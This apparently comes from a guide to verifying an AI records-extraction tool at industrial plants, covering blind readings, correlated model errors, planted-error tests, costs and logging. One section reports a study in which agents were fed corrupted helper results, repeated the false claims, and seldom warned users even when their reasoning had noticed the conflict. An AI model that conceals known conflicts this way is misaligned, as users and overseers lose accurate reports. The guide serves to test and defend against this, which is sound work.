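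Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The observers recorded whether each check was independent or "primed", meaning one nurse had shared information that could influence the other, for example by reading out the dose.

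Only 36 of the required checks (1.0%) were independent. A further 3,296 (92.5%) were primed, and the rest were incomplete or not done. Where the hospital required double-checks, the researchers found no significant link between doing them and making fewer errors, even though a manager counting signatures would have seen excellent compliance. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence would have helped.

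For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they double-checked 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses. Perhaps nurses who asked for a check had a doubt and wanted a real answer, though an observational study can't establish this.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, helps explain how checks stop being independent. Staff were short of time and colleagues, and they repeatedly checked the same familiar drugs. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer who has approved 400 correct pressure readings in a row will probably feel the same way about the next one.

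A check can fail even when it covers the right item. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses' double-checks caught none of the 29 errors that could still have been caught. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

Other evidence is more favorable to double-checking. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarizes a simulation in which two nurses detected more errors than one. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered in practice.

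*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why nurses skip checks. The causes include interruptions, heavy workloads, a low sense of risk and the lack of a second nurse. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Better training alone won't fix most of these problems. An operator that wants independent checks has to schedule time for them and limit them to records where an error could hurt someone.

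### Reading the record before the answer

Suppose the tool reports 780 psi for segment 12, and the middle digit on the form is worn. An engineer who has seen the tool's answer expects 780 and can easily mistake a worn 2 for an 8. In a blind reading, the engineer reads the form, enters the value in an empty box, and sees the tool's value only after saving. Software compares the two values and sends any mismatch to another person.

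If the tool and the engineer each misread one value in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on one value in 10,000, or five values in a database of 50,000. The software will miss an error of this kind only if both entered the same wrong number. In practice, worn digits will cause both to misread the same value more often than this, which is why level 3 also requires a separate document.

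A blind reading checks how the tool read a form but not whether it chose the right form, such as segment 12's 1991 form instead of the 1968 one. For at least a sample of values, the engineer should therefore find the form without the tool, starting with only the question and the segment number.

The software has to enforce the order, because people won't follow it voluntarily for long. It should hide the tool's value and any highlighting on the page until the engineer has saved a reading, and it should keep that first reading even if the engineer later changes it. Blind reading works best for single values. For a summary, the nearest equivalent is the list of required facts that an engineer writes before seeing the tool's version.

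### When models check models

Having a second language model check the first is much cheaper than paying an engineer to do it, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, so using two of the best models doesn't guarantee independent checks.

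Models' errors can overlap more in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

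Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, which is close to what an AI grader does when it checks a claim against a passage. Kohli compared their judgments with the majority view of 100 people and used a standard formula:

Effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

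Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The items were hard sentences, and a third of the sample came from those people disagreed on most, so unanimous models should do better on clearly printed test forms. But it would still be a mistake for an operator to treat unanimous agreement as near-certainty.

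Choosing a more varied panel of AI judges doesn't make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth only 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. Running one model several times is an even weaker check. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Terra generally agreed with one another more than with the reference answers people had prepared.

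There is also good evidence that model checks are useful. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a model received a document and the values that a first model had extracted from it, and could correct those values. The share of correct values rose from 73.3% to 80.5%, and from 61.1% to 76.6% on harder cases. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), several models extracted data from 18 research articles. The researchers found errors in their own reference data where almost all the models disagreed with it.

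A model that reviews a finished table can also approve wrong entries. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a table that people had compiled. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 cells that were wrong because the researchers had swapped entries between rows and between columns, and it cited page numbers to support them. Newer models may do better, but swapped entries are the same kind of error as a pressure recorded under the wrong segment.

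This suggests calling in a person when models disagree, and still having a person check level 3 values when they agree. If three models read "welded" on an old drawing and the database lists the pipe as seamless, a person should check which is right.

### Agents that repeat a helper's mistake

A model can also fail to question text that another model passes to it. Ontario Power Generation's most advanced filings system, for example, relies on summaries from helper models. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement in September 2026.

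The researchers used 45 documents: 15 nineteenth-century novels, 15 research papers old enough for the models to have seen in training, and 15 newer papers. Fourteen models each had to summarize three named documents at a time. For each document, a helper returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. The researchers prepared two corrupted versions of every summary. One replaced a main claim with a false one, and the other kept the true claims and added a false one. In the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, one false claim was that the Transformer used convolution instead of attention.

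The agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases when it replaced a true one and in 27.3% when it was an addition. For replacements, the rate ranged from 22.5% for Gemma 4-31B to 61.4% for the smaller Gemma 4-12B. An agent that left out a false claim may not have detected it, because a short summary of three documents omits a lot anyway.

The agents repeated false claims about the newer papers more often than about the older ones, probably because they had no memory of the newer papers to check the helper's claims against. They would have no memory of plant records either. Agents did much worse when they had to rely on a helper's report to answer questions about a long document, repeating the false claim 94.7% of the time.

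Yang and colleagues also corrupted the results in two other tasks, web search and arithmetic, and measured how often agents warned the user. Only 4.2% of the final answers that used a false result contained a warning. In the arithmetic runs where Qwen 3-235B-Think gave the false result, its reasoning referred to a conflict 96.0% of the time and included the correct value 64.2% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that an answer without a warning is correct, but software that scans the reasoning for signs of conflict might catch errors that the answer doesn't disclose.

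In tests on six models, telling agents to verify doubtful results slightly cut the share of false claims they repeated in the summary task, from 39.0% to 35.2%. Telling them to compare the results with their own knowledge cut it to 29.3%, but accuracy with honest summaries fell from 68.1% to 63.7%. For plant records, changing the design makes more sense, so that the helper returns the exact passage with each claim and the main model can open the document. The tester can then corrupt 50 helper summaries in a test copy and count how many false claims reach the final answer.

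### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a tool extracts 50,000 values and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 500 errors. A checker who catches 90% of those errors leaves 50.

Now suppose the checker is a second model that has the same blind spot as the tool for 278 of the 500 errors, such as worn digits that both read the same way. It catches none of those. It still catches 90% of the other 222, or 200 errors, so its overall catch rate is 40%:

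Errors left = 278 + 22 = 300

Adding a third model with the same blind spot would catch about 20 of the remaining 22 and leave 280. If a person read the values blind instead and caught 90% of the 300, 30 would remain. This assumes the person finds these 300 errors as easily as any others, which is optimistic for worn digits.

The checker looks about equally good in both cases if the operator measures only how often it agrees with the tool. With a 90% catch rate, the checker flags 450 values and agrees with the tool on the other 99.1%. With a 40% catch rate, it flags 200 and agrees on the other 99.6%, so the worse checker has the higher agreement rate.

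### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The operator can measure the catch rate by planting errors among the values a checker reviews and counting how many the checker finds. Someone who doesn't do the checking prepares 100 wrong values and mixes them into the normal queue over several weeks, because finding too many at once would make checkers unusually alert. The software keeps a list of the planted values and blocks them from the register, whether or not the checker catches them.

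If the checker catches 82 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between 73% and 89%. The result also gives an estimate of the real errors that got through. Suppose the checker found 410 real errors in the same period:

Real errors in total ≈ 410 ÷ 0.82 = 500

Errors missed ≈ 500 − 410 = 90

Using the ends of the range instead, the number missed could be anywhere from about 50 to 150.

The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A random wrong number on a clean form is too easy to spot. The best source of planted errors is the tool's own past mistakes, such as a pressure taken from the neighboring row, a reading in kPa labeled as psi, or the certificate of pump P-101B filed under P-101A. The operator should calculate the catch rate for each type of error, because an average of 82% could hide a rate of 20% for values taken from the wrong row.

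Hospitals already run such exercises for their staff. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight planted hazards, but only 55% noticed that a drug had the wrong strength or form. They completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check. Managers can use an exercise like this to see which parts of a procedure people follow, but participants know they are in an exercise, so they may perform better than usual. Mixing errors into ordinary work gives more realistic results.

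Staff should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not where they are. If managers use the results to punish individuals, people will start searching for the planted errors and warning one another about them. A low catch rate more often means that the queue is too long or the scans are hard to read than that a reviewer was careless.

### What the checks cost

A blind reading of all 50,000 values at three minutes each takes 2,500 hours. If a review of the tool's answer takes one minute, reviewing everything takes 833 hours. Suppose that blind reading catches 90% of the 500 errors, and that review, with its automation bias, catches 40%. Both rates are only illustrative, so an operator should replace them with the results from planted errors:

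| Method | Hours | Errors caught | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the tool's value | 833 | 200 | 4.2 |
| Blind reading | 2,500 | 450 | 5.6 |

Blind reading catches 250 more errors but takes 1,667 more hours, or 6.7 hours for each extra error. That time is well worth spending to correct a pressure limit, but not the date on a cover letter. Limiting blind reading to 10,000 safety-critical values reduces the total to 500 hours.

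As errors become rarer, preventing each one takes more checking time. In the children's hospital, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes. In the older comparison of one and two checkers, the second person prevented fewer than one error per 1,000 doses. Together, these figures imply about 124 hours of checking per error prevented, though they come from different hospitals. Pressure to drop the checks will therefore grow as a tool improves, and dropping them will be reasonable for minor fields.

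Checking every answer can use up all the time a tool saves. In the Ontario pilot, the assistant cut the median task time by 5.9 minutes, less than the 6.4 minutes that one hospital double-check took. Checking takes a smaller share of the time saved when the tool replaces a long search. If the tool saved half of the 15,000 hours a year that Diablo Canyon's staff spend searching, 500 hours of blind reading would use up 7% of the time saved.

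### When to repeat the tests

Test results apply only to the version of the tool and the collection of records that were tested. Yang and colleagues point out that companies change or retire the models they offer online, so even careful researchers may be unable to reproduce a result. Upgrades can also make a tool worse, as GPT-5.1's lower faithfulness score showed.

| What changed | What to test again |
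|---|---|
| The language model, including an update by the supplier | Faithfulness, coverage, abstention and proposed changes; reading of scans if the model reads them; planted errors if it checks another model |
| The prompt, meaning the standing instructions to the model | Faithfulness, coverage and abstention |
| The search index, filters or the way the software splits documents | Recall, revision status and abstention |
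| A new type of document, such as microfilm or handwritten logs | Completeness, reading accuracy and recall for that type |
| The people who check, or their workload | Catch rate on planted errors |
| Nothing that the operator knows of | A small fixed set of questions every week |

The weekly test is meant to catch unannounced changes. Fifty questions with known answers can reveal a sudden failure but not a slow decline. The operator should ask the supplier for notice of every model change and keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

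Comparing the two versions question by question shows more than comparing their averages. Suppose the old version answers 190 of 200 questions correctly and the new one 180, with 12 answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be only about 1.3%. The 12 new errors can also show what went wrong, for example if they all involve tables. Since models can answer the same question differently each time, the tester should run each version several times before concluding that the upgrade caused the errors.

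A fixed set of test questions gradually becomes less useful because staff repair the records and prompts behind every failure. Replacing some questions each year with recent ones from users keeps the test realistic, while retaining the rest lets evaluators compare results over time.

### What to log

To let somebody reconstruct an answer years later, the log should contain:

- the question, the user and the time
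- the versions of the model, prompt and index
- every search the tool ran, with its filters and the documents and revisions it returned
- the passages that the model received, including any summaries from helper models
- the answer, and which links the user opened
- for a blind reading, the value the checker saved, when they saved it, and when the software showed them the tool's value

The last item, which the hospital's signatures lacked, lets a manager calculate how many checks were really independent. If someone completes a three-minute reading in five seconds, or matches the tool on 5,000 values in a row without one typing error, they may be copying the answer from another screen. There may be an innocent explanation, so it is better to ask the person than to accuse them.

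The saved passages also show whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the language model.

### Making errors easy to report

Users will notice some errors that the tests don't cover, such as a valve that the tool places on the wrong side of a road. A button next to each answer should let them report an error in a few seconds and attach the log automatically. The user picks "wrong value", "missing record", "out of date", "wrong equipment" or "should have answered", and can add a note. They shouldn't have to prove the error or know the right value. A junior technician who doubts an answer that a senior engineer has already used needs a way to say so without a confrontation.

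A named person should read every error report. If the reported answer could affect work in progress, that person should stop its use the same day, then search the log for everyone who received the same value. After the correction, the question should go into the test set, and the user who reported the error should hear what happened, because people soon stop reporting errors if they never get a reply.

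The number of errors users report is a poor measure of how many the tool makes. Suppose staff check a random sample of last month's answers and find 40 errors, of which users had reported six. The reporting rate is 15%, so 30 reports in a month would suggest about 200 wrong answers. If reports fall from 30 to five after an upgrade, the tool may have improved, or users may have stopped opening the source records. Staff can find out which by checking a new random sample of answers.
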